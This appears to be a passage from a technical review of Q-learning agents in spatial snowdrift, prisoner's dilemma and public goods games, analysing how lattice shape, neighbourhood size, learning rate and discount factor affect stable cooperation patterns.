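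Ding and colleagues call both patterns semi-stable within the gap. The pattern from the lower range withstands slips by cooperators but not by defectors, and the reverse is true of the pattern from the higher range. As b rises through the gap, the first pattern becomes less stable and the second more stable.

On the triangular lattice at α = 0.5 and b = 0.59, near the middle of its gap, a frustrated agent with three cooperating neighbours earns 0.705 per neighbour by cooperating and 0.795 by defecting. In the 1:2 pattern it defects, its best reply. But when one of its cooperating neighbours defects for a round, the agent's Q-value for defecting falls by 0.133, more than the difference of 0.09, and it switches to cooperation. In the 2:1 pattern the same agent cooperates. When a defecting neighbour cooperates for a round, the agent's Q-value for cooperating rises by only 0.049, too little to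 make cooperating look better.

The two patterns are therefore half-stable in different ways. In the 1:2 pattern every agent plays its best reply, and the pattern fails only when a slip disturbs it. In the 2:1 pattern the frustrated agents would do better to defect even if nobody slipped. Based on these settled values alone, the 2:1 pattern should disappear from the gap, yet the simulations show both kinds of domain there. The 2:1 domains probably survive because slips keep turning frustrated defectors into cooperators, and because the pattern breaks up slowly, as each agent that defects gives its cooperating neighbours a reason to keep cooperating.

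### When agents learn too fast

Ding and colleagues call the cases that contradict their condition abnormal scenarios. One kind appears at high α on the two lattices with frustration. With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the condition predicts that the 2:1 pattern is stable on the triangular lattice for b from 0.18 to 0.59, and the 3:1 pattern on the Moore lattice for b from 0.13 to 0.28. Yet snapshots at b = 0.28 on the triangular lattice and b = 0.2 on the Moore lattice show only small scattered nuclei. The number and average size of the domains hardly change over time, whereas in the normal case the nuclei grow and merge. Ordered domains therefore cover very little of the lattice, and the cooperation level falls with b much as it does where no pattern is stable.

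The von Neumann lattice avoids this failure. At α = 0.9, its calculated range of b starts at 0.29, which matches the simulations, where the checkerboard forms at b = 0.75 but not at b = 0.1.

The condition assumes that a pattern already exists and describes whether it repairs a flaw. That assumption does not hold here, because a run starts from disorder, where an agent's neighbours keep changing their actions. Ding and colleagues attribute the failure to agents that respond too strongly to their neighbours' latest actions, so that their Q-tables do not keep a stable structure.

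For example, a frustrated cooperator in the Moore 3:1 pattern at b = 0.2 earns 0.95 per neighbour by cooperating and would earn 0.9 by defecting. If it tries defection in a round when seven neighbours cooperate instead of six, it earns 1.05. With α = 0.9 its entry for defecting then rises by 0.135, more than the 0.05 gap between the two actions, but with α = 0.1 it rises by only 0.015. This coincidence requires two exploratory moves in the same round in a finished pattern, but it is common in a disordered region.

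Such coincidences also mislead agents on the von Neumann lattice, so they cannot be the whole explanation. The lattices also differ in how many neighbours can play the wrong action for the pattern before an agent's best reply changes. In the checkerboard at b = 0.75, defecting remains a defector's best reply when two of its four neighbours are wrong, and a cooperator is indifferent when one is wrong. In the triangular pattern at b = 0.28, one wrong neighbour out of six does not change the best reply of either type. In the Moore pattern at b = 0.2, one wrong neighbour out of eight does not change a defector's best reply, but a single extra cooperator changes a frustrated cooperator's. Agents at the edge of a nucleus surrounded by disorder have many wrong neighbours, so a nucleus has much less room to grow on the frustrated lattices.

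Results on random networks give some support to the role of frustration. Ding and colleagues found flat stretches there at low α that disappeared as α rose, whereas those on the von Neumann lattice, with the same number of neighbours, persisted. A large random network has few triangles, but it contains longer loops with an odd number of agents, and cooperators and defectors cannot alternate all the way round an odd loop. Amaral and colleagues gradually turned a triangular lattice into a square one by deleting its diagonal links, and in their model the cooperation level tracked the amount of frustration. Repeating this with fast Q-learners would be a more direct test, and would show at what level of frustration nuclei stop growing.

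Simultaneous updating may add to the difficulty. Sysi-Aho and colleagues noted that the cooperation level could oscillate if all their discontented agents switched at once. Letting each agent switch only with a small probability should damp the oscillation. The Q-learners in Ding and colleagues' model all act at once, but a low α plausibly has a similar effect, because a single round rarely changes an agent's preference.

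### When far-sighted agents play at high b

The other kind of abnormal scenario appears when γ and b are both high, and it affects all three lattices. Ding and colleagues show snapshots for α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 at b = 0.95 on the von Neumann lattice, 0.8 on the triangular lattice and 0.9 on the Moore lattice. According to the condition, one pattern should dominate in each case. Domains of the expected kind form and grow, but then stop growing, leaving disordered regions between them. The domains are larger on the von Neumann lattice than on the other two, so frustration worsens the disorder but does not cause it. The random networks deteriorate in the same way.

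The assumption of 1-step recovery breaks down here. Ding and colleagues point out that it suits short-sighted agents, whereas γ determines how much future rewards count. They do not calculate the effect, but the update rule shows one way a high γ slows recovery. An agent in a settled pattern returns to the same state every round, so the Q-table entry it updates is also the future value used in that update. Each round therefore multiplies an error in that entry by 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 0.1, the error halves in about 7 rounds at γ = 0.1, but in about 69 rounds at γ = 0.9.

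In a checkerboard, one of a defector's four neighbours defects through exploration about once in 50 rounds. At γ = 0.1, the effect on the defector's Q-values is almost gone before this happens again. At γ = 0.9, about 60% of the effect remains, so the effects of successive defections can add up, and the defector no longer starts from the settled Q-values that the derivation uses.

When b is high, cooperators earn much less than defectors. In a checkerboard at b = 0.95, cooperators earn 0.05 per neighbour and defectors earn 1.95. Suppose an agent in a disordered region has been earning 0.5 per round by defecting, so that its entry for defecting is about 5 at γ = 0.9. If its neighbours then settle into defection, its best option is to cooperate, which has a long-run value of 0.5. But while it keeps defecting and earning nothing, its entry for defecting shrinks by only 1% per round and takes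 about 230 rounds to fall to 0.5. With γ = 0.1, the corresponding tenfold fall takes about 25 rounds. Until the agent switches, its neighbours may change their own actions in response to its defection. This is probably why the domains do not take over the disordered regions, though Ding and colleagues did not examine individual Q-tables there.

Far-sighted agents may also prefer behaviour that a one-round comparison cannot capture. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed Q-learners that play a public goods game in groups of five on the von Neumann lattice, where a contribution of 1 returns r̂ to every member. Near the point where cooperation first appears, two habits compete. Either nobody ever contributes and everybody earns 0, or an agent and one other member take turns contributing, so that the agent earns r̂ − 1 in one round and r̂ in the next.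 Ignoring exploration, taking turns is worth more when (r̂ − 1) + γr̂ > 0, or r̂ > 1/(1 + γ).

Here the threshold depends on γ, because the two habits differ over two rounds instead of one. It also depends on the exploration rate ε, because an exploratory move interrupts the alternation. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, Li and colleagues' full formula gives a threshold of 0.531, and their simulations give about 0.533.

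A similar cycle is conceivable in the snowdrift game. If all agents in a checkerboard swapped actions in every round, each would earn 1 per neighbour on average. At b = 0.95, that is twenty times what a permanent cooperator earns and about half of what a permanent defector earns, so far-sighted cooperators would gain much from the cycle, while defectors would lose much. Ding and colleagues do not report such cycles, and it is unknown whether attempts at them contribute to the disorder.

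The limits of a one-round analysis are clearest in the strong prisoner's dilemma. The same derivation applies, but m and n drop out because defecting always earns b more than cooperating. Defectors keep their preference if b ≥ α/(k − α), and cooperators keep theirs only if b ≤ α/(k − α). With four neighbours and α = 0.1, this threshold is 0.026, well below the b = 0.1 that Ku and colleagues use in their main runs. At that value, no arrangement of neighbours can keep an agent cooperating by this mechanism. This fits the conclusion in the review by Zheng and colleagues that cooperation in that game depends on a high γ as well as a low α.

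## Prisoner's dilemma: how many neighbours support cooperation

In the strong prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns b more per neighbour than cooperating, so immediate best replies cannot sustain a mixture of cooperators and defectors as they do in the snowdrift game. A far-sighted learner keeps cooperating only because of payoffs in later rounds.

### What the neighbours have to give back

An agent's payoff per neighbour is (1 + b)x, where x is the share of its neighbours that cooperate, minus b if the agent itself cooperates. At b = 0.1, a cooperator loses 0.1 for each neighbour, and the neighbour gains 1.1, which is 11 times as much. The cooperator recovers its loss only if its action leads more of its neighbours to cooperate later.

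Suppose that cooperating once causes a share s of the neighbours to cooperate in the next round when they would otherwise have defected. The return is γ(1 + b)s, which exceeds the cost if

s > b/(γ(1 + b)).

For b = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, at least about 10% of an agent's neighbours would always have to copy its last action to support cooperation. That means one neighbour out of four, or two out of twelve.

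Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, mixed Q-learners with tit-for-tat players and grouped the learners by how many of their four neighbours played tit-for-tat. Learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours came to prefer defection in all ten of their states. Those with one began to cooperate, and those with two or more preferred cooperation in every state.

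Ordinary learners reciprocate less sharply, because each reacts to the number of cooperators among its k neighbours, and any single agent is only one of them. Suppose that an agent's chance of cooperating rises linearly with the share of its neighbours that cooperate, and is higher by σ when all of them cooperate than when none do. One agent's cooperation then raises each neighbour's chance by σ/k. The first round of replies makes up for the payoff the agent gives up by cooperating only if σ is above roughly 0.1k, which is 0.30 with three neighbours, 0.40 with four and 0.81 with eight. With ten or more neighbours, σ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. These limits are not strict, because replies to the replies add something, but the return on cooperating shrinks as neighbourhoods grow.

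### Learners with one to twelve neighbours

In a study dated 25 August 2026, Ku and colleagues tested every number of neighbours k from 1 to 12, using 2,500 agents on a 50 by 50 lattice with b = 0.1, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. An agent's state is the number of its neighbours that cooperated in the last round, so its Q-table grows from 4 entries at k = 1 to 26 at k = 12. The state does not include the agent's own last action, which Ding and colleagues included in their snowdrift model.

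Each agent takes its neighbours from the closest sites first. An agent with up to four neighbours draws them at random from its four nearest sites. An agent with five to eight has all four nearest sites and draws the rest from the diagonals. An agent with nine to twelve has all eight surrounding sites and draws the rest from those two steps away.

Cooperation rose with the number of neighbours, k, peaked at a modest level at k = 3, and then fell. If runs of cooperation last T_C rounds and runs of defection last T_D, an agent cooperates roughly T_C/(T_C + T_D) of the time. Half the switching rate times T_C gives a second estimate, because each run of cooperation involves two switches.

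| Neighbours | Average run of cooperation (rounds) | Average run of defection (rounds) | Share of rounds with a switch | Estimated f_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | very short | very long | 0.02 | about 0.01 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 0.089 | 0.29 to 0.36 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | – | 0.29 |
| 12 | 1 | – | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The estimates are too coarse to rank two neighbours against three, where cooperation peaks in the simulations. They indicate that roughly three agents in ten cooperate under the best conditions and fewer than one in ten with twelve neighbours. As the number of neighbours rises from two to about six, runs of cooperation and defection both get shorter and agents switch more often. Beyond six, runs of defection lengthen again and switching declines.

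Ku and colleagues repeated the experiment on Barabási–Albert scale-free networks, in which most agents have few links and a few hubs have very many. Cooperation was highest among agents with four neighbours, and the hubs hardly cooperated. Under imitation, the hubs usually cooperate most and support cooperation in the rest of the network.

The discount factor mattered more than the learning rate. At γ = 0.7 or below, cooperation was negligible for every k, and Ku and colleagues conclude that it depends on a long-term perspective. However, the incentive to reciprocate hardly changes between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.7, with the share of neighbours that must respond rising only from 10% to 13%. In the two-player game, win-stay, lose-shift is a best reply to itself once γ exceeds b, so 0.7 would be far more than enough. The lattice learners therefore seem to fail because they cannot learn the value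 of being reciprocated, even where it would benefit them.

### How the state hides the reward for cooperating

Part of the difficulty is that the state leaves out the agent's own last action. Suppose a defector cooperates for one round while exploring. It updates its entry for cooperating before its neighbours can react, using the reward it has just received and the value of its new state. That state counts the neighbours that cooperated in the same round, and they chose their actions before seeing the agent's, so defecting would have led to the same state and earned b more. An isolated act of cooperation therefore always looks worse than defecting by b, however the neighbours respond afterwards.

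The responses can raise the entry for cooperating only if the agent is still cooperating when they arrive. This is possible when cooperation lasts six or eight rounds. With twelve neighbours, cooperation lasts a single round, so the responses arrive after the agent has gone back to defecting and raise its entry for defecting instead. Including the agent's own last action in the state would remove this obstacle, because cooperating and defecting would then lead to different rows of the table. It would also let agents learn win-stay, lose-shift, which a count of neighbours alone cannot express. Ku and colleagues did not try this larger state.

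The importance of long runs may also explain the effect of γ. While an agent keeps cooperating and its neighbours respond, a lasting rise of 0.1 in its reward can raise its Q-value for cooperating by up to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.33 at γ = 0.7. The immediate advantage of defecting is 0.1 in both cases, so an agent with a higher γ can build up a larger preference for cooperating before the next disturbance.

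Ku and colleagues measured these preferences by subtracting the entry for defecting from the entry for cooperating in each row. For three and four neighbours, the average difference was negative in every state, which is why cooperation stayed modest. The difference was less negative when more neighbours cooperated, and in every state, some agents preferred to cooperate. The share of these agents rose with the share of cooperating neighbours, and in almost every state it was slightly higher for k = 3 than for any other neighbourhood size. Similarly, many people in public goods experiments contribute more when others do.

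Agents with small neighbourhoods plausibly learn this conditional cooperation, but in large neighbourhoods some of it may be left over from the start of the run. With twelve neighbours and a cooperation level of 0.07, an agent whose neighbours acted independently would see eight or more of them cooperate less than once in 2 million rounds, apart from the opening rounds. Its Q-table entries for those states would stay close to their random starting values, which favour cooperation in half of all tables. Ku and colleagues note that the most cooperative states are too rare to matter in practice.

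### Too little information, or links that run one way

Ku and colleagues treat neighbourhood size as a measure of information. They explain the peak at three or four neighbours by arguing that an agent then has enough information in a table still small enough to learn. With one or two neighbours, it has too little information about its surroundings to detect opportunities for reciprocity, and it settles rigidly into defection. With many neighbours, it has more states than it can learn about, so it never forms a stable policy.

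The rise from one neighbour to three may have a simpler cause, which is that more links become mutual. Each agent draws its own neighbours, and Ku and colleagues describe no step that makes the choice mutual. When a neighbour has not also chosen the agent, the neighbour's payoff and state do not depend on the agent, so cooperating cannot bring a direct response. If agents draw independently, the share of links that run both ways is 25% with one neighbour, 50% with two, 75% with three and 100% with four. Between four neighbours and twelve, it never drops below 83%.

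At k = 1, three quarters of the agents would do best to defect no matter how much they knew. The rest would resemble the two-player pairs in which each player saw only the opponent's last action, which sustained cooperation only at small b, and even then unstably. Ku and colleagues attribute the little remaining cooperation to exploration. This is nearly right, but an agent that defected except when exploring would switch actions in about 1% of rounds, half the measured rate.

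One-way links cannot fully explain the results. In a scale-free network, where links run both ways, cooperation still peaked at degree 4 rather than at the lowest degree, 2. On the lattice, it peaked at three neighbours, although only four gives fully mutual links. Observing more than two neighbours may therefore have a real benefit. But the scale-free result compares agents of different degree who play one another within a single population, so a well-connected agent's surroundings affect the level of cooperation recorded for its neighbours. Running the lattice experiment with mutual links for two and three neighbours would settle whether the benefit is real. A honeycomb lattice provides such links for three.

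### Why cooperation falls with more neighbours

The length of the runs makes it harder to explain the fall by agents' inability to fill large tables. At k = 12 and a cooperation level of 0.07, states with four or fewer cooperating neighbours account for more than 99.9% of rounds if neighbours act independently. Even the rarest of these five states would occur about 13,000 times per agent in 2 million rounds, and exploration alone would make the agent try its less-favoured action there more than 60 times. Agents rarely sample the remaining states because those states rarely occur, so poor estimates there would affect few of their choices.

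A weaker version of the explanation still holds. Because the neighbours keep learning, an old estimate can be wrong even if it was based on many samples, and an agent with more rows in its Q-table updates each one less often. In the state with four cooperating neighbours, the agent would update the entry for the less-favoured action only about once every 30,000 rounds.

The behaviour at k = 12 is also far from random. Ku and colleagues call it chaotic and nearly random because agents switch actions 14 times as often as they explore. But agents that tossed a coin every round would switch in half of all rounds and cooperate in half, whereas these agents cooperate in about 7% of rounds, one round at a time. They look more like defectors who keep trying cooperation and finding that it lowers their payoff.

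Two other mechanisms could produce the same decline without overload. The first is the dilution of reciprocity calculated above, since each agent's action matters less to neighbours who have more cooperators around them. The second is that rewards vary less from round to round when agents have more neighbours, because each reward is an average over those neighbours. If each neighbour independently cooperates with probability 0.3, the share of cooperators an agent meets has a standard deviation of 0.26 with three neighbours and 0.05 with a hundred. When rewards are steadier, the entry for defecting falls below the entry for cooperating less often, so a run of cooperation has fewer chances to begin.

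The hubs help to separate these explanations. Dilution should not affect them much, because how strongly a neighbour responds to a hub depends on how many links the neighbour has, and many of a hub's neighbours have only a few. Hubs should therefore gain about as much from cooperating as other agents do, yet they almost always defect. Overload predicts erratic switching, but hubs keep defecting for very long stretches. Steady rewards would explain both why hubs defect and why they persist, though Ku and colleagues did not measure how steady the rewards were.

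Their tests of the learning rate do not show which account is right either. A higher α lowered the peak level of cooperation in small neighbourhoods and raised cooperation in large ones. They reason that a fast learner loses useful experience where samples are plentiful but learns sooner where they are scarce. A higher α also makes Q-values fluctuate more, which could raise cooperation in large neighbourhoods merely by making agents try it more often. Not all fluctuations help, however. Zheng and colleagues report in their review that adding Lévy noise, which includes rare and very large shocks, to payoffs raised cooperation among learners, while adding ordinary Gaussian noise did not.

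In all of these runs, the Q-table grows with the number of opponents. An experiment could separate the two effects by letting agents play with twelve neighbours but observe only whether cooperators were a minority, half or a majority of them, which takes three rows. If cooperation recovered, the larger table would explain its decline; if not, the number of opponents would. The dilemma strength also stayed at 0.1. At b = 0.2, neighbours would have to return almost twice as much, so the peak could move or disappear.

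### A model without space

To check whether the learned preferences account for the peak, Ku and colleagues built a model that ignores the positions of the agents. For each state s, they took from the simulations the fraction π(s) of agents that prefer cooperation there. An agent in that state then cooperates with probability

p(s) = (1 − ε)π(s) + ε/2.

The model treats all k neighbours as if they were in the same state as the agent, so each cooperates independently with probability p(s). In the paper, the probability of moving from one state to the next is a double sum over neighbours that start cooperating and neighbours that stop, but this simplifies so that the next state follows a binomial distribution with k trials and success probability p(s). Repeating this transition until the distribution of states stops changing gives the share ρ(s) of time spent in each state, and the cooperation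 level is the sum of ρ(s)p(s) over all states.

The model reproduces the rise and fall of f_C with k, including the peak at moderate k. This is a weaker test than it appears, because the model takes its preferences from the simulations for each k. If p(s) rises linearly from p₀ when no neighbour cooperates to p₀ + σ when all do, the model gives f_C = p₀/(1 − σ) for every k. With p₀ = 0.2 and σ = 0.4, f_C is 0.33 for both two and twelve neighbours. In the model, the number of neighbours alone can therefore change f_C only if the response is curved. Most of the peak must come from the input preferences, so the model does not explain why agents with three neighbours learn to cooperate more.

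The model is least accurate at two, three and four neighbours. Ku and colleagues attribute this to correlations between neighbouring agents, which the model assumes are absent. Its predictions match the simulated states perfectly at k = 1, where nearly all agents defect and the outcome is easy to predict. They also improve as k grows beyond four, because each agent's neighbourhood becomes more like the whole population.

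When agents have three neighbours, each agent makes up a third of what a mutual neighbour observes. If it cooperates for several rounds, that neighbour becomes more likely to cooperate, which in turn makes the agent more likely to continue. The two agents are therefore not independent, though they may be in different states because their other neighbours differ. The model fails most at the neighbourhood sizes where cooperation is highest, which suggests that such exchanges contribute to cooperation.

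### Four, six and eight neighbours

In this experiment, only k = 4, 8 and 12 give complete neighbourhoods, with the same shape for every agent. The first two are the von Neumann and Moore neighbourhoods. Cooperation falls beyond the peak, so it is higher on the von Neumann lattice than on the Moore. Under imitation, the order is usually reversed.

At k = 6, each agent's neighbours are its four nearest sites and two of its four diagonal sites, drawn at random. A triangular lattice would require every agent to draw the two sites on the same diagonal, and each agent has a one in six chance of drawing any particular diagonal. The random draws produce an irregular network with some one-way links and a varying number of shared neighbours. The cooperation level at k = 6 therefore adds a point to the curve of cooperation against k but gives no information about the triangular lattice.

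The runs with four and eight neighbours do not isolate the effect of lattice shape either, because going from four to eight doubles the number of opponents, adds four rows to the Q-table and introduces triangles of mutual neighbours. Flores and colleagues used the kagome lattice to isolate the effect of overlap among imitators. It would do the same for Q-learners, since agents on it have four neighbours and the same ten-entry table as agents on the von Neumann lattice.

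### Whether learners form clusters

Ku and colleagues conclude that cooperation among their agents neither requires nor shows obvious spatial patterns. This is unsurprising, since clusters do not protect learners as they protect imitators. Short-range order is still possible. A snapshot would not show pairs or small groups that cooperate for a few rounds and then stop, but the errors of the model without space suggest that something like them exists. Measuring how often neighbours play the same action, compared with chance, would show how strong the effect is.

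Geng and colleagues list network reciprocity among five mechanisms that promote cooperation between learning agents, but they use the term for the effect of local interaction in small groups. By that definition, a peak in cooperation at three or four neighbours is a form of network reciprocity, even without the compact clusters that the term implies for agents that imitate each other.

According to the review by Zheng and colleagues, Wang, Shi and Zhou (2025) did find spatial reciprocity among learners in *Spatial reciprocity under reinforcement learning mechanism*, but only when agents interact and learn within overlapping local neighbourhoods. The agents in the study by Ku and colleagues meet this condition at k = 4, 8 and 12, since each plays with exactly the agents whose actions it counts. If the condition instead means that adjacent agents must share neighbours, the runs with k = 8 and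 12 still meet it. Overlap may therefore be necessary for spatial reciprocity, but it is evidently not sufficient.

The difference is likely due to the information the agents learn from. The review attributes the result to local interaction coupled with "local strategy learning". If agents in that model learn from what happens to their neighbours as well as from their own payoffs, they can compare sites, as imitators do. The results of Mangold and colleagues support this explanation, since clusters appeared among their learners only after copying a neighbour became an available action.

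Jia, Guo and colleagues (2021) simulated this distinction in *Local and global stimuli in reinforcement learning*. Their "global" players receive the signal that strengthens or weakens an action from the whole neighbourhood, while their "local" players consider only their own performance. Global players sustained cooperation and local players did not. The agents around global players also showed stronger conditional cooperation, which the researchers attributed to spatial patterns with stronger boundaries around cooperative clusters. By this definition, the agents of Ku and colleagues are local players.

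The source of the signal matters so much because even a small share of the neighbours' payoffs makes cooperating the better reply. At b = 0.1, the threshold share, b/(1 + b), is only 0.09. However, shared rewards do not always lead to clusters, as the chessboard pattern of Yang and colleagues shows.

Experiments with people give some reason to expect that the number of neighbours matters even without clusters. People on fixed networks do not always cooperate more than people in mixed groups. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, approximately reproduced when they do, using the Bush–Mosteller rule, under which an agent repeats actions that turned out well and drops those that did not. The outcome depended on the ratio of benefit to cost and the number of neighbours. Ku and colleagues vary the number of neighbours in their lattice runs only at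 a ratio of 11. They call for experiments in which people play with neighbourhoods of different sizes.

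## Public goods games: learning in overlapping groups

Agents play the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game in pairs. The public goods game, which Flores and colleagues used to compare lattices under imitation, instead has groups of agents share a common pot.

### The game on a lattice

Each site is the centre of one group, made up of the agent there and its k nearest neighbours. A group has G = k + 1 members, and each agent belongs to G groups, the one centred on its own site and the k centred on its neighbours. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) defines the game on the von Neumann lattice, where each agent belongs to five groups of five.

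Each cooperator contributes 1 to the pot, which is multiplied by the gain factor r and split equally among the G group members. In a group with n_C cooperators, a cooperator earns r n_C/G − 1 and a defector earns r n_C/G.

In a group of five with two cooperators and r = 3.5, the pot grows from 2 to 7 and each member receives 1.4, so a cooperator nets 0.4 and a defector 1.4. If one of the cooperators had defected, it would have earned 0.7 instead of 0.4. Contributing always lowers an agent's payoff by 1 − r/G, here 0.3, but raises the group's total by r − 1, here 2.5. The dilemma exists for r between 1 and G.

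Models differ in which groups count towards an agent's reward. If only the group centred on the agent counts (the focal version) and agents play one action everywhere, the game is a strong prisoner's dilemma in disguise. Its dilemma strength is

b = (G − r)/(G(r − 1)),

with all payoffs multiplied by r − 1, which makes no difference to a Q-learner's eventual choices. For G = 5 and r = 3.5, b is 0.12. If the agent instead adds up its earnings from all its groups, its reward also depends on agents it never meets as neighbours.

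| Lattice | Neighbours | Group size G | Other agents who affect a summed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| von Neumann | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Triangular | 6 | 7 | 18 |
| Moore | 8 | 9 | 24 |

This longer reach changes the outcome even among imitators. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, found that an intermediate level of copying noise best supports cooperation in pairwise games on the square lattice, but that there is no such optimum in groups of five. They concluded that large groups alter the effective interaction network.

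### Imitators and learners on the same lattice

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, ran the game on a 100 by 100 von Neumann lattice with either imitators using the Fermi rule or Q-learners. A Q-learner's state records only whether cooperators outnumber, equal or fall short of defectors among its four neighbours, so its Q-table has three rows and six entries. Its reward is the focal payoff. The learning parameters were α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01.

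Cooperation appeared among the imitators at r ≈ 4.59, or 4.80 if all of them updated at once, and among the learners at r ≈ 3.29. By the formula above, 3.29 corresponds to a prisoner's dilemma with b ≈ 0.15, near the b = 0.1 at which Ku and colleagues found modest cooperation with four neighbours. The learners' threshold is therefore roughly what one would expect from the pairwise results.

The size of the learners' advantage depends on the payoff rule. In *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), agents on a 200 by 200 von Neumann lattice sum their earnings from five groups, and imitators cooperate from r = 3.7 onwards. At r = 4.4, about 76% of imitators cooperated, whereas tabular Q-learners ended with slightly fewer cooperators than defectors. Some Q-learners cooperated at low r, but their share never rose above 60%, even at r = 6. The result at r = 6 casts doubt on the learning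 itself, because an agent then gets back 1.2 for every 1 it contributes and there is no dilemma left. If the paper's training horizon of 1,000 iterations also applied to the Q-learners, their tables had probably not settled.

In the snapshots of Zheng and colleagues, imitators formed clusters by network reciprocity at r = 4.60, just above the threshold for imitators. The clusters kept changing shape while the cooperation level stayed around 0.13. The learners, at r = 3.32, just above the threshold for learners, took longer to settle and formed no apparent clusters. Their cooperators were scattered evenly over the lattice.

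The scatter cannot be completely random, however. Zheng and colleagues report that cooperators earned less than defectors at first but later earned more on average. In this game that is possible only if cooperators average at least 5/r − 1 more cooperating neighbours than defectors do, or about 0.5 more at r = 3.32. Cooperators must therefore form pairs or clusters that are too small or too brief to stand out in a snapshot.

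Xie and Szolnoki (2025), in *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol*, also saw no massive cooperative clusters among learners that collect from all five groups, although reputation raised cooperation in their model. Clusters do appear when agents learn where to go instead of whether to contribute. In Zhang and Zhao's (2026) *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, agents with fixed roles as cooperators or defectors use tabular Q-learning to move around a ring of 64 patches, and the cooperators gather where the resource they produce is richest. The harm from crowding outweighs the benefit of the extra resource, so total welfare falls below that of random movement.

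### How cooperation restarts from defection

About half the learners cooperate at the start. Defectors earn more, so agents learn to defect, and most of them soon have more defecting than cooperating neighbours. Their state no longer tells them whether one neighbour cooperates or none. At r = 3.32 the payoffs in the two situations are:

| Cooperating neighbours | Payoff for cooperating | Payoff for defecting |
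|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Defecting is better in both rows. But among defectors, an agent's Q-value for defecting shrinks, as it did for Mangold and colleagues' agents. Here it shrinks by 1% per round. If the agent last cooperated next to another cooperator, its Q-value for cooperating may still be positive, in which case it eventually tries again. If it cooperates alone, it loses 0.34 and usually soon goes back to defecting. If a neighbour cooperates in the same round, both earn 0.33 and their Q-values for cooperating can rise.

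An attempt at cooperation starts this way, but, as in the prisoner's dilemma, it lasts only if neighbours cooperate in response. At γ = 0.9, the attempt is worthwhile if it brings in more than 0.56 extra cooperating neighbours on average. At γ = 0.3, it would need to bring in more than 1.7. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found cooperation at this r only when γ was high and α was low.

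Zheng and colleagues followed one agent's Q-values in the state with mostly defecting neighbours. The value for cooperating minus the value for defecting was mostly just below zero, with short positive spells in which the agent cooperated. These spells were more frequent at r = 3.4. Zheng and colleagues attribute them to foresight, since agents try to avoid ending up surrounded by defectors. This can be only part of the reason, because the three-row Q-table does not distinguish having no cooperating neighbours from having one.

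### When agents may abstain

In a third version, agents can also stay out of the game and receive a fixed income of 1. These loners take no share of the pot, which the remaining members divide. The threshold for cooperation fell to r ≈ 2.02.

This number follows almost entirely from the payoffs. In a group without defectors, each cooperator earns r − 1 however many others cooperate, which exceeds the loner's income once r > 2. A cooperator surrounded by loners faces no dilemma, since it gets back its whole contribution multiplied by r. The low threshold therefore marks where contributing becomes better than staying out, and is little evidence of whether learners can overcome free-riding.

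At r = 2.11, the number of loners rose first, while cooperators and defectors declined. Once defectors had almost disappeared, cooperators recovered until they were about as numerous as the loners. Neither can take over completely, because a single defector in a group of cooperators would earn 4r/5 = 1.69, more than the 1.11 each player earns when all cooperate. Defectors lose out to loners, and loners to cooperators. This cycle produced travelling waves on the lattice in earlier imitation models, but Zheng and colleagues saw none among learners.

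Between r = 2.13 and r = 2.50, cooperation fell as r rose, even though a higher r rewards contributing. Loners stayed at about half the population and defectors gained. Payoff comparisons help explain this. From r = 2 to r = 2.5, abstaining remains the best choice in the same neighbourhoods. Defecting next to two cooperators and two defectors begins to earn more than 1 only at r = 2.5, as does cooperating next to three cooperators and one defector. Within the range, a higher r therefore raises what defectors earn without making cooperation the best choice in any new neighbourhood. Zheng and colleagues found that the Q-value for defecting overtook the one for abstaining, so agents wavered between the two and became harder for their neighbours to predict. An intermediate γ gave the most cooperation within this range, whereas a higher γ always increased cooperation outside it.

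### Two transitions and a faint chessboard

Li and colleagues used the same lattice and groups of five, which they describe as a hypergraph (a network whose links can join more than two agents). Each agent chooses a separate action in each of its five groups. An agent's state in a group consists of the number of other members who contributed in the last round and its own last action there, so there are ten possible states. Each agent updates its Q-table only after the game in its own group, but uses it in all five groups.

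Cooperation rose sharply near r̂ = 0.534 (r ≈ 2.67) and again near r̂ = 0.803 (r ≈ 4.0), where r̂ = r/G is the return on each unit contributed. Imitators needed r̂ ≈ 0.96 (r = 4.8), the value that Zheng and colleagues found for imitators updating together.

The first rise comes well before the 3.29 of the three-state learners, probably because of the richer state. At the first rise, as described earlier, an agent and one other member start to take turns contributing. This requires the agent's state to record whether it contributed last time. In the three-state table, both rounds of the exchange fall into the same row, so the agent cannot learn to alternate.

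Cooperation changed over time in a different way in each regime. Below the first threshold, it declined slowly, then collapsed after about 10,000 steps and approached zero. Between the thresholds, it also collapsed, but then recovered and settled at a medium level. Above the second threshold, it dipped only slightly before rising to a high level.

In the middle regime, Li and colleagues found a chessboard pattern when they averaged each group's cooperation over 100 million steps. Unlike the checkerboard of the snowdrift game, it can't be seen in any single round, because the two sets of squares differ only in how often their agents contribute. At r̂ = 0.72, agents on one set contributed to their own group's pot 36% of the time, and those on the other set 58%. The agents that free-ride more often sit at the centres of the more cooperative groups, often with three or four neighbours who keep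 contributing. Near each threshold the pattern breaks up into blurred patches, and at r̂ = 1 it has almost disappeared.

Li and colleagues inferred the effect of this pattern by comparing lattices of different sizes. A chessboard does not fit a lattice with an odd side length, and the mismatch disturbs a larger share of a smaller lattice. Below r̂ = 0.803, cooperation was lower on small odd lattices than on even ones, and above it cooperation was higher. The chessboard thus supports cooperation in the middle regime and reduces it in the high one. A plausible reason is that alternation lets some agents keep contributing when full cooperation cannot last, but at higher r̂ protects free-riders whose neighbours would otherwise stop supporting them.

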